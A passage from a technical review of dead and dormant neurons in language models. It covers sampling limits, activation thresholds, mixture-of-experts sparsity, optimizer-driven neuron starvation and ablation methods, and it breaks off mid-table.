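The detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. No layer of the 66B model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Duplicate neurons would cover the same tokens, so these don't look like copies of one another.

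Token detectors make up only 0.2% of the neurons in the 66B model, which has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, or about 2.4 million in total. The first half of the network has more than 20 neurons for every token in the vocabulary, yet only about a fifth of tokens have a detector. The definition of a detector is strict, and some early neurons detect two- or three-token phrases instead. Still, the model clearly doesn't have a separate neuron for each token, even though it has enough neurons for that.

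### Neurons that track position

While looking for dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. This led them to search for neurons that respond to position. They measured the mutual information between a neuron's firing and the token's position, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other:

I = (1/T) Σ_pos [ f_pos log(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) log((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f)) ]

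Here T is the length of the text (2,048 tokens), f_pos is the neuron's firing rate at a given position and f is its overall firing rate. If position makes no difference, f_pos equals f everywhere and I is zero. A neuron that is always on at half of the positions and always off at the rest has the highest possible I, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if its I exceeded 0.05.

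In the smaller models, the most common kind of position-dependent neuron switches on and off at regular intervals along the text. Ten neurons in the second layer of the 125M model have nearly the same pattern, each shifted by a different amount, so that together they cover every position. None of them is redundant, though someone who compared only their overall firing rates might think they were duplicates. The larger models have no neurons of this kind and encode absolute position less precisely.

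Voita and colleagues also trained their own versions of the 125M model. A version given no explicit information about position still developed positional neurons, but not the banded kind. In the ordinary version, the bands appeared only in the model trained for 300,000 batches and not in those trained for 50,000 or 150,000, so a neuron's role can emerge late in training.

The cut-off of 0.05 excludes the positional neurons that fire least often. A neuron that fires on exactly the first ten positions of every text has a value of only about 0.03, even though position alone determines when it fires. It fires on about 0.5% of tokens, and no description of the text's content would explain when. It would look dead to anyone who sampled tokens only from the middle of documents.

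### What silence in 20 million tokens allows

Voita and colleagues recognise that their dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. They say this would fit their account equally well, as another case of neurons dedicated to particular patterns. Someone deciding whether to prune the neurons would still need to know whether they ever fire, however, because removing a neuron that responds to a rare pattern could change the model's output when that pattern appears.

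The earlier limit for a neuron that is silent on a million tokens shrinks in proportion to the size of the sample. A neuron with firing rate p stays silent through N independent tokens with probability (1 − p)^N, and setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/N

or about 1.5 activations per 10 million tokens when N is 20 million. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, put the models' training corpus at roughly 180 billion tokens. A neuron at the limit would fire some 27,000 times over that corpus. The planned learning-rate schedule ran over 300 billion tokens, so some text may have come up more than once, in which case the figure could be as high as 45,000.

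The table gives the same calculation for a range of firing rates:

| Firing rate | Expected activations in 20 million tokens | Chance of appearing dead | Activations in 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | About 2 in a billion | 180,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 14% | 18,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.2 | 82% | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.02 | 98% | 180 |

A neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens will probably appear dead, even though training had about 1,800 occasions to adjust it. (This assumes that it fired at the same rate throughout training, which it need not have done.)

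This limit is much looser for real text because topics cluster. Suppose a neuron responds throughout any passage on some obscure subject. Twenty million tokens make up only about 10,000 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the subject could occur in about 3 passages in 10,000 and still be missing from the sample. At that rate, the training corpus would contain about 27,000 such passages, each with perhaps hundreds of activations.

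The choice of text also affects which neurons appear dormant. Voita and colleagues name diverse sources, but these don't include patents, film subtitles or novels, all of which were in OPT's training corpus. A neuron that responds to subtitle formatting might therefore never have fired in their tests.

None of this shows that the dead neurons do anything. In a layer of the 66B model where 70% of neurons are dead, more than 25,000 neurons would have to respond only to patterns missing from the sample, which seems like a lot. If the layer had so many neurons for very rare patterns, we would also expect it to have many for slightly less rare patterns, and those neurons would have fired once or twice in the sample.

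Ecologists estimate how many species a survey has missed by counting those seen once, twice, and so on, and the same method should work for neurons. If the sample doubled, the number of previously silent neurons that would fire is roughly the number of neurons that fired exactly once in the original sample, minus the number that fired twice, plus the number that fired three times, and so on. The estimate is less reliable when firings are clustered, but a layer where almost no neurons fired just once or twice probably has few rare detectors that a somewhat larger sample would reveal. It could still have neurons for triggers that never appear in that kind of text.

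### The lazy neuron phenomenon

A neuron can be inactive on nearly every token without being dead. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of neurons that are active on a single token. In T5-Base, an early Google language model with ReLU neurons, about half were active before training, as expected with random weights. By the end of training, the average was about 3%, ranging from 1.1% to 12% across layers.

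Image models and T5 models of many sizes showed the same pattern. Deeper models were sparser, and in a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active. Wider layers had more active neurons, though a smaller share of the total, so the extra neurons were not simply idle.

Sparsity doesn't show that neurons represent meaningful features. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on completely random labels, in every layer fewer than 10% of neurons were active. Sparsity also emerged when they used random images, and when they generated new random data throughout training so that no example was repeated. They suspect that the training process lowers activations, whatever the data.

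An average of 3% active neurons could mean that the same 3% always fire and the rest are dead, or that every neuron fires some of the time. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron in T5's first layer fired on 409,600 tokens. None was dead, and 99% fired on more than 1% of tokens. About 93.5% fired on less than 10% of tokens, while a few fired about half the time. The other layers behaved similarly.

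In both T5 and the larger OPT models, very few neurons fire on any single token, but only OPT has large numbers of dead neurons. Sample size can't explain the difference, because the OPT sample was about 50 times larger, which should have made its neurons less likely to appear dead.

ReLU became less popular after these models, but some developers have returned to a squared version of it, which also gives exact zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured activations in Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model that uses squared ReLU, on about a million tokens of web text. On average, 92.7% of its feed-forward activations were zero, with averages from 86% to 97% in the individual layers they list. Each layer has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,600 were active on a typical token. In a smaller model, with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training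 to 82%.

The overall share of zeros in Nemotron-H hardly varied between passages and never fell below 91.8%. That consistency is useful for saving memory, the study's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the same neurons are active in each passage.

### Choosing a threshold when nothing is exactly zero

In a gated model, how many neurons count as inactive depends on the threshold chosen for their activations. The threshold is hard to choose because activations don't seem to fall into two groups, one near zero and the other well away from it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the activations of a neuron in Gemma 3 4B, a gated model from Google, which have a sharp peak at zero and long tails in both directions.

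A Laplace distribution, which falls away exponentially on each side of zero, has roughly this shape and shows what goes wrong. If b is the average distance from zero, the share of activations between −t and t is

1 − e^(−t/b)

The neuron is inactive on 10% of tokens with a threshold of 0.1b, 63% with a threshold of b, and 95% with a threshold of 3b. No point on the curve is a natural cutoff between active and inactive.

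Researchers have used several rules to choose which activations to keep. The simplest is a fixed cut-off. Another keeps a fixed share of the activations on each token, choosing the largest. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a third rule, top-p, which keeps the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total.

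Suppose a layer has six neurons with activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.4 keeps four of them. A rule that keeps the largest third keeps two. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three, because 5, 3 and 1 add up to 9 of the total of 10. The sparsity for the same token is therefore 33%, 67% or 50%, depending on the rule.

Each rule suits a different purpose. Keeping a fixed share of activations assumes a level of sparsity rather than measuring it, but it still shows which neurons' activations are never among the largest. Top-p adapts to how concentrated the activity is, and doubling every activation in a layer doesn't affect it. Szatkowski and colleagues use top-p to find out how many activations a model can do without, which requires intervening on the model as well as recording its activations. A fixed cut-off comes closest to the idea of a dead neuron, but what counts as a small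 activation can differ between models and layers.

Singh and Sajjad used a fixed cut-off to look for dead neurons in several models. For OPT they required an activation of exactly zero on all the data, and for the other models they required every activation to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. Phi-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, without a gate:

| Model | Type of neuron | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
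|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | Gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | Gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B | Gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The result for Phi-2 shows that dead neurons are not peculiar to ReLU. The table doesn't establish that gating prevents them, because the models differ in many other ways and the test for a dead neuron is very hard for gated neurons to meet. A single value outside the range makes a neuron count as alive, and a gate that is only moderately closed can let through more than 0.1. The table is good evidence that these gated models have almost no neurons that always stay near zero in the layers tested. It doesn't show that nearly all their neurons do something useful, since a neuron with constant background activity of 0.15 would count as alive.

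### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their small feed-forward blocks, called experts, unused on any given token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses.

Many neurons barely activate even in the experts that run. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that most activations within the experts of conventionally trained models are small. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined one expert in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,048 Wikipedia samples and found that about 55% of its activations were within 0.003 of zero.

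Park and colleagues then kept only the largest 5% of the expert's activations, those above about 0.2. Of the expert's 512 neurons, 284 never passed this threshold, while fewer than ten passed it more than 2,000 times each, compared with an average of 235. They conclude that the neurons in these layers use their parameters very inefficiently and that developers could prune some of them.

This seems premature. If the average of 235 covers all 512 neurons and represents the 5% of activations that passed the threshold, the expert received only about 4,700 tokens. That is the relevant sample size, because the expert's neurons could not fire on tokens sent to other experts. By the same calculation as for OPT, a neuron that never passed the threshold could still pass it on about one in 1,600 of the tokens its expert receives. The sample also came from a single source, so an expert that mainly handles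 other kinds of text might have received few of the tokens its neurons respond to.

In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's firing rate also depends on whether it is measured over all tokens or only over those routed to its expert. If an expert receives one token in 32 and one of its neurons fires on 5% of those, the neuron's firing rate is 5% within the expert but only 0.16% over all tokens. The neuron looks dormant at 0.16%, even though it fires on the tokens it receives about as often as many neurons in an ordinary layer do. An audit that ignored routing would label large numbers of neurons dormant just because the model has many experts.

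### Whether silent neurons stay silent

Researchers have to follow the same neurons over many tokens to distinguish sparsity on one token from lasting dormancy. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) did this for OPT-6.7B and found that, on average, about half of its neurons stayed unused through the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia text. If every neuron fired independently on 3% of tokens, only about 1% of neurons would stay unused for that long. A comparison based on the model's own sparsity levels also showed that OPT reuses neurons within a text more than chance would predict.

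Some neurons stay silent throughout a text because they are dead, but others do so because the text keeps to one subject and style. A neuron for Python code is unlikely to fire in an article about a battle. Because the tokens in a text have so much in common, a neuron's silence over 150 of them is only slightly better evidence that it is dormant than silence on one.

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B the same questions in ten languages. They called a neuron non-activated on a question if its activation was zero or below in all ten. On any one question, non-activated neurons were the most common type overall, but in a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of them stayed inactive across all the questions. When the researchers looked at every token of an input rather than just the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout.

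Fewer neurons stay silent through one input than through a whole set of questions, probably because the test across questions used only the last token of each. Those last tokens play similar roles in similar questions, so they vary less than the tokens within a single question. The 10% silent across questions is therefore best treated as an upper limit, since many of those neurons might well have fired on other tokens in the same questions.

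The turnover may be less dramatic than it looks, because a neuron counts as active whenever its value is above zero. A neuron that goes from −0.01 on one question to 0.01 on the next has therefore switched from inactive to active. The study shows that very few neurons in BLOOMZ are always below zero, but it doesn't show that all the others respond strongly to something.

Wang and colleagues take their result as a reason for caution in pruning, which seems right for a model like BLOOMZ but doesn't apply to every model. *Aurora* (2026) found that nearly all the neurons in Rnj-1 that were dead on one kind of text were also dead on the others, and links this to the Muon optimizer. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counted over 30% of neurons as dead, over about a million tokens at a time, in models trained with an L1 penalty.

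Models that reason at length before answering let researchers observe neurons over a much longer stretch of related text. In *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in two such models, versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, as the models worked through mathematics and science problems. They divided each neuron's activation by the length of the layer's activation vector and called a neuron important if the result exceeded 0.05. The threshold is high because the squares of these values add up to 1, so at most 400 neurons in a layer can exceed it on the same token.

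| Model | Important neurons that fired at least twice | Median gap between firings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 23 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72% | 21 tokens |

Most strongly active neurons thus stop firing for a sentence or so and then fire again. Kim and colleagues describe this as periodic, but the median gap doesn't show that the neurons fire at regular intervals. A neuron that fired at random on 3% of tokens would also have a median gap of about 23 tokens. Either way, anyone who judged these neurons by a window of ten or twenty tokens would often see no firing.

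The remaining important neurons, about a quarter, passed the threshold only once in the output. Some may have responded to a step that the solution needed only once, while others may have barely passed the threshold by chance. Recordings of activity can't distinguish these cases, because a single strong activation looks the same whether or not the answer depended on it. If a recording had left out the part of the output where a neuron passed the threshold, that neuron would have appeared inactive.

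## Training experiments on why neurons fall silent

Recordings show which neurons are silent but not why. In a training experiment, researchers keep the training text the same, change one part of the training setup, such as the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), and check whether the silent neurons disappear. If they do, the text alone can't explain the silence.

### How a ReLU neuron dies

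Training moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes with that weight. Take a ReLU neuron with input weights w, bias b and output vector v, and let z = w · x + b. With δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients on one token are

∂L/∂w = (v · δ) x if z > 0, and 0 otherwise

∂L/∂v = ReLU(z) δ

A ReLU neuron's output and derivative are both zero when its pre-activation z is negative. If z is negative on every token, the neuron gets no gradient, so gradients can't bring it back.

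A dead neuron in a transformer can recover, because its input x keeps changing as the earlier layers train. Weight decay alone can't revive a neuron without a bias, because it shrinks w but leaves the sign of w · x unchanged.

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, found neurons in this condition. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 47 billion tokens, using a gated layer with ReLU in place of SiLU. For a large fraction of neurons, the vector of gate weights ended up less than a thousandth as long as the average in the same matrix. Weight decay may be the cause, but the amount it shrinks a vector depends on the learning rate, for which the paper gives two values. A vector that received no gradient from the start would shrink to about 1/1,200 of its original length at a learning rate of 0.003, but only to about a seventh at 0.0008.

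Weights this small are better evidence that a neuron is dead than its silence on a sample of text. Normalisation fixes the length of x, so the gate value can't exceed the length of the gate weights times a constant. In this model, even an input pointing exactly along a dead neuron's gate weights would give a gate value only about 4% as large as an average neuron gets from a random input. No passage, however rare, could therefore activate such a neuron strongly unless its other weights were enormous.

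Training with SiLU and switching to ReLU for the last few percent of steps made the near-zero vectors disappear, but the model was no better than one trained with ReLU throughout. Lomeli and colleagues got a better model only when they also chose at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs during the main part of training. Its validation loss was 2.138, compared with 2.161 for ReLU throughout and 2.122 for SiLU. They credit the improvement to the disappearance of dead neurons, but the late switch alone also removed those neurons, without the same benefit.

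### Why smooth gated neurons can still starve

SiLU has a slope almost everywhere, so a gated neuron nearly always gets some gradient. With g = gate · x and u = up · x, the three gradients are

∂L/∂gate = SiLU′(g) u (v · δ) x

∂L/∂up = SiLU(g) (v · δ) x

∂L/∂v = SiLU(g) u δ

A neuron whose gate input g is far below zero on every token gets almost no gradient, because SiLU(g) and its slope are both tiny at such values.

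Small weights can have a similar effect. When g is close to zero, SiLU(g) is about g/2, and the gradient for each of the neuron's three vectors scales with the product of the other two vectors' lengths. If all three vectors are a tenth of their usual length, the gradients are about a hundredth of their usual size.

The effect of small gradients depends on the optimizer. Adam, the most common one, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still move at a normal speed. Muon, which several developers of large models have adopted, transforms the gradients of a whole weight matrix together, and this can leave some neurons with almost no update.

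### Starvation under Muon

Muon keeps a running average M of a matrix's recent gradients. For the gate or up weights, M has one row per neuron. Any such matrix can be written as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where Σ contains the strengths, or singular values, of M's independent directions. Muon sets all these strengths to 1 and updates the weights with U Vᵀ. This evens out the directions but not necessarily the neurons.

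Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and the rows of M are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). Muon changes them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the second neuron's update becomes a hundred times larger. Now suppose there are three neurons, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). The first two rows already have length 1 and cover both input directions, so Muon leaves M almost unchanged, and the third neuron's update stays a hundredth as large as the others. Gate and up matrices in ordinary transformers have more neurons than inputs, so they resemble the second case.

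*Aurora* puts this in terms of leverage. The leverage ℓ_i of neuron i is the squared length of row i of U, which is also the squared length of the neuron's update before Muon applies the learning rate. If row i of M has a length of at most ε, then

ℓ_i ≤ ε² / σ²

where σ is the smallest singular value of M. In words, a neuron whose recent gradients are small compared with the weakest direction in the whole layer's gradients must get a small update. For the third neuron above, ε is 0.01 and σ is 1, so its leverage is at most 0.0001, compared with an average of 2/3. The bound is uninformative if σ is itself close to zero.

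A small update leaves the neuron's weights small, which keeps its gradients small and leads to another small update. In the models that *Aurora* trained with Muon, updates to the neurons' output vectors were also uneven. The paper suggests that when a neuron's input weights receive small updates, little gradient reaches its output vector.

Neurons in those models fell into two groups, one with leverage near the average and one with leverage near zero. The groups hardly changed after some early instability. In a version with squared ReLU, the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early in training and never recovered.

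### Dead neurons in two open models

To see whether this happens outside its own experiments, *Aurora* examined two open models that their developers had trained with Muon. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters and ordinary feed-forward layers. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters and a single ordinary feed-forward layer, its first. The researchers froze the weights, ran text through each model and accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps. They counted a neuron as dead if

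- its leverage was below 1% of the average for both the gate and the up weights
- its root-mean-square activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

They repeated the count on two collections of web text, one of code and one of mathematics:

| | Rnj-1 | Laguna-XS.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons counted | 524,288, in all layers | 8,192, in the first layer |
| Dead, depending on the text | 5,626 to 5,633 (1.1%) | 2,338 to 2,341 (28.6%) |
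| Share of these dead on every kind of text | 99.8–99.9% | 99.8–100% |

Nearly all of Rnj-1's dead neurons are in the early layers. Beyond layer ten, the share never reaches 0.1% of a layer's neurons.

*Aurora* concludes from the overlap that these neurons contribute little to the model and are not just specialised for one kind of data. The overlap rules out neurons that activate only on code or only on mathematics, but not neurons for patterns missing from all four collections. The test can also misclassify a rare detector as a dead neuron. A neuron that is silent except on one token in 50,000, where its activation is ten times the layer's median, has a root-mean-square activation of about 4.5% of the median. That is low enough to count as dead if its leverage is also low, which is likely for a neuron that gets a gradient on so few tokens.

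In a finished model, a neuron may also have small gradients because it has already learned its feature. The researchers use the activation criterion partly for this reason, and in later layers they did find neurons with low leverage but large activations. They describe the study of open models as preliminary.

Laguna-XS.2 allows a comparison between experts and ordinary layers within one model. Its experts have fewer neurons than inputs, so their matrices resemble the two-neuron example, in which Muon enlarges small updates. The researchers found no dead neurons in the experts they inspected, as the theory predicts. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Rnj-1 has dead neurons in several early layers, not just the first. But the experts differ from ordinary layers in more than shape, since each expert processes only some of the tokens.

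### Evening out the updates

The simplest remedy is to compute Muon's update and then rescale every neuron's row to the same length. *Aurora* calls this U-NorMuon and applies it only to matrices with more neurons than inputs. U-NorMuon removed the dead neurons in every setting the researchers tried, but rescaling the rows makes the directions uneven again. The paper's main proposal, an optimizer also called Aurora, alternates between evening out the row lengths and the directions until both are nearly even.

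The researchers trained models of two sizes on 100 billion tokens each and tested them on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Optimizer | Average, 340M parameters | Average, 1.1B parameters | MMLU, 1.1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 | 29.7 |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 | 38.8 |

At the smaller size, U-NorMuon also lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561. But at the larger size its average score was below Muon's, even though it had no dead neurons. Reviving neurons therefore can't be the whole reason for Aurora's better results.

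Some of the gain probably comes from calculating U Vᵀ more precisely, since Muon usually approximates it because the exact calculation is slow. In a separate comparison at 340 million parameters, replacing a common approximation with the exact calculation lowered the loss from 2.607 to 2.577, without any attempt to even out the neurons.

The improvement at 1.1 billion parameters also comes mostly from one test, MMLU. Without it, Muon averages 59.7 and Aurora 59.8. The jump on MMLU is weak evidence that revived neurons store more facts, because U-NorMuon also revived them and scored slightly below Muon on that test.

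Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as the researchers widened the feed-forward layers, which is a better sign that neuron starvation matters. Extra neurons lower the average leverage and give Muon more neurons to under-update. The comparison doesn't include Adam, so it can't show whether Muon produces more dead neurons than the optimizer it often replaces.

### Dead neurons under an L1 penalty

Researchers at Sakana AI and NVIDIA wanted silent neurons because a computer can skip the calculations for activations that are exactly zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, they trained gated models with ReLU and an L1 penalty on the activations. At the recommended penalty strength, an average of only 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active per token, so more than 99% were zero, with little loss in performance.

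More than 30% of the neurons were also dead at that strength, and stronger penalties increased the number. The study describes these neurons as permanently inactive, although its window of about a million tokens is short for detecting rare patterns.

Most of them fell silent within the first 1,000 or so of the 30,000 training steps. The penalty can explain this timing. When a neuron is active, the penalty pulls its activation down by the same amount whether or not the neuron is useful. Few neurons are useful at the start of training, so the penalty can push many of them below zero, where ReLU's gradient is zero.

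The penalty has no special effect on rare features, because a neuron that fires on one token in a million incurs it only on that token. A rare detector should therefore survive if it reduces the loss substantially when it fires and has time to form.

The researchers tried two ways to prevent death in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. One was to train for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then introduce it gradually over another 5,000. The other was to look for neurons whose gates were always negative and, after every step, replace their gate weights with a mixture of 90% old weights and 10% random noise. Both methods removed nearly all the dead neurons:

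| Training method | Active neurons per token | Mean accuracy on benchmarks | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| Penalty from the start | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| Same penalty, with noise added to dead neurons | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| Delayed penalty, 15 times as strong | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

The row with added noise is the most useful for this question because the penalty strength and the number of active neurons stayed the same. Bringing back nearly a third of the neurons left cross-entropy essentially unchanged and raised accuracy by 0.4 points, which may be chance. If the layers had been badly short of neurons, as in the toy models of superposition, we would expect the extra neurons to help more.

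That conclusion has two weaknesses. The noise may have made neurons fire without giving them a useful role. The revived neurons also might have learned features too rare to affect average loss or these benchmarks.

### Dormancy in reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied dormancy longest in reinforcement learning, where the dormancy score comes from. Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons accumulate as an agent trains, and that giving them new starting weights helps the agent keep learning. This suggests that the agent had lost capacity it needed. But an agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, whereas a language model usually trains on a fixed mixture of text, so it may not lose capacity in the same way.

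Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, investigated why neurons fall silent in agents that play Atari games. The first part of each network, the encoder, kept its random starting weights, and only the layers after it were trained. The first trained layer had 64 ReLU neurons. In Pong, only 3 to 6 of them were alive (active on at least 1% of screens) at the end of training.

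Norton traces this largely to the inputs' offset, which is the distance of their average from zero divided by their spread:

offset = |mean of x| / √(total variance of x)

For a neuron with random weights and no bias, the average of w · x is typically about k standard deviations from zero, where k is the offset. Most of a Pong screen never changes, so the encoder's output on Pong has an offset of about 27. Nearly every neuron therefore starts either on for all screens or off for all screens, and those that are off get no gradient. Neurons that start on can die later, because one update shifts w · x in the same direction on every screen, and with 3,136 inputs that shift can be large.

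Subtracting the average screen from every screen reduced the offset to about 0.7 and left 59 to 63 neurons alive. All the agents trained on these centred screens reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none of the original agents did so within 50 million. Centring also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the offset.

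However, keeping more neurons alive did not reliably improve learning. In the game Breakout, centring also kept more neurons alive, but scores did not clearly improve. Dividing the layer's learning rate by 49 raised the number of living neurons from between 9 and 26 to between 36 and 46, but the agents scored worse, though a low learning rate can slow learning regardless of how many neurons are alive.

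Norton also raised the offset of GPT-2's activations before training sparse autoencoders on them. The median share of dead units rose from 0.2% at the natural offset of 0.9 to 99.1% at eight times that offset. Most of the units dead at the higher offset were alive at the start and died within the first 50 steps, so the offset can kill neurons during training as well as at initialisation. An offset of 0.9 is far below Pong's, so this mechanism may matter little for feed-forward neurons in language models, unless other layers have much larger offsets. Researchers could measure those offsets without any training.

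Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, point out that resetting dead neurons discards whatever they had learned, which could be a problem if an old feature becomes useful again. They instead use a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards having perpendicular directions of equal strength. The penalty acts on the weights directly, so it can change the weights of a ReLU neuron that gets no gradient from the task. As the active neurons' weights change, the penalty turns the dead neurons' weights away from them, and some dead neurons start to fire again.

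Rosseau and colleagues report such revivals in small networks that learn a series of tasks. Their formula suggests that revivals are less likely in transformers, because in a layer with more neurons than inputs, the live neurons can satisfy the penalty by themselves. The penalty then shrinks the dead neurons' weights towards zero instead of reviving them.

### Setting neurons aside instead of deleting them

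If starved neurons are useless, deleting them should do no more harm than storing them for later. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026) compared deletion with storage in networks with three layers of 300 ReLU neurons. The networks first learned five kinds of small images. Then digits and letters became common, old Japanese characters appeared in one task out of 20, and the other two kinds disappeared.

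From that point, a separate rule that used neither the labels nor the loss decided which neurons to keep. Each layer had a fixed budget, shared among its neurons according to how active each one was and how strongly the next layer's neurons used it. Neurons with large shares could divide, and the rule removed those whose shares stayed very small. One version deleted them, while the other stored the original neurons with their weights and brought one back when its share would have reached the average for its layer.

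Storing the neurons preserved more accuracy on the Japanese characters in all four comparisons:

| Optimizer | Budget | Advantage of storing over deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100 | 3.8 points |
| Adam | 50 | 4.6 points |
| Plain gradient descent | 100 | 1.2 points |
| Plain gradient descent | 50 | 2.2 points |

Accuracy on the common images was about the same either way. The stored neurons also returned when they were needed. With Adam, a task with Japanese characters brought back 122 to 151 neurons, while a task with common images brought back 3 to 8. Storing neurons leaves a somewhat larger network in use, but when Jin and Li compared networks that used the same amount of computation, storing neurons still gave an advantage of about 2.5 to 3.6 points with Adam.

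Many other starved neurons were useless. Before the rule took effect, Jin and Li had silenced each neuron in turn to see which images it mattered for. In one setting with Adam, within 100 tasks the rule removed 98% of the neurons that mattered for no images, 67% of those that mattered most for the images that had disappeared, and 44% of those that mattered most for the common images. Low use was therefore some evidence that a neuron was expendable, but it wasn't reliable.

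This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that quiet neurons can hold rarely needed content. Its relevance to language models is limited by the size of the networks and by how they were trained. The neurons learned the Japanese characters while those were common and became quiet only afterwards, whereas a language model has to learn its rare features from rare examples.

### Rare patterns or failed training

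The neurons in OPT's early layers may be silent because there are too few patterns to detect there, or because they respond only to very rare ones. The training experiments suggest a third possibility, that these neurons could have become useful but training stopped updating them.

The evidence that failed training causes dead neurons is strong in the models where researchers changed the training method. Dead neurons disappeared when researchers kept the same kind of text but evened out Muon's updates, delayed an L1 penalty or trained with SiLU first. The near-zero gate weights are even stronger evidence, because they rule out a rare trigger without a search for the right text. The overlap in dead neurons across code, mathematics and prose in Rnj-1 is weaker evidence, because it rules out only broad specialisation.

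None of these results settles the case of OPT. Its developers did not use Muon, so the leverage argument doesn't apply, but its ReLU neurons can die in the classic way. One could test this from the weights alone. If x has length r after normalisation, a neuron's largest possible input to ReLU is

r|w| + b

If the upper bound on the neuron's pre-activation is negative, no text can activate the neuron. If the bound is well above zero, some rare text might activate it, although the model might never produce the required input x.

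Failed training does not by itself explain why silent neurons are concentrated in early layers. Muon can deprive neurons of updates in any layer with more neurons than inputs, yet Rnj-1 has almost no dead neurons beyond layer ten. Failed training and a lack of useful patterns may each be part of the explanation. If early layers have fewer useful patterns to detect, more of their neurons will have small gradients at the start, and the optimizer or activation function can then keep those neurons from becoming useful. These neurons would contain no hidden features, but their number would depend on both the text and the training method.

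Models trained with U-NorMuon could help test this combined account, because they contain neurons that Muon would have starved. If the additional neurons in early layers respond to words or phrases that no neuron detects in the matching Muon model, those layers still had patterns left to learn. If they mostly duplicate other neurons, the layers already had enough neurons.

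## What happens when dormant or weakly active neurons are removed

The most direct way to test whether a trained model needs a neuron is to remove it and see what gets worse. But two researchers can remove the same neuron and reach opposite conclusions if they replace its activation with different values or test the model on different text.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a sample of text. Resampled ablation uses the value that the neuron took on some other input. If the replacement value is r, the layer's output changes by

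(r − h_i) v_i

The choice of r matters a great deal for quiet neurons:

| Neuron | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampled ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.15 | Takes a constant vector away from every token | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| At 10 on one token in 10,000, otherwise at 0 | Changes only the rare tokens | Changes the rare tokens and adds 0.001 elsewhere | Changes the rare tokens and puts a stray 10 on about as many others |

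Zero ablation could make a neuron with constant output look essential, because later layers have adapted to the vector it adds. Mean ablation is more useful here because it shows that the neuron carries no information about the input. A developer could delete the neuron and add the same constant to the layer's output. For a neuron that detects a rare feature, zero and mean ablation give nearly the same result, but resampling does damage when it inserts strong activations on inputs that lack the feature.

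Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the choice matters in practice. They also tried peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value. The peak and the mean differ most when a neuron has two typical values, since the mean then lies between them and the neuron may never take it. They removed a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of two language models and measured the loss:

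| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 |
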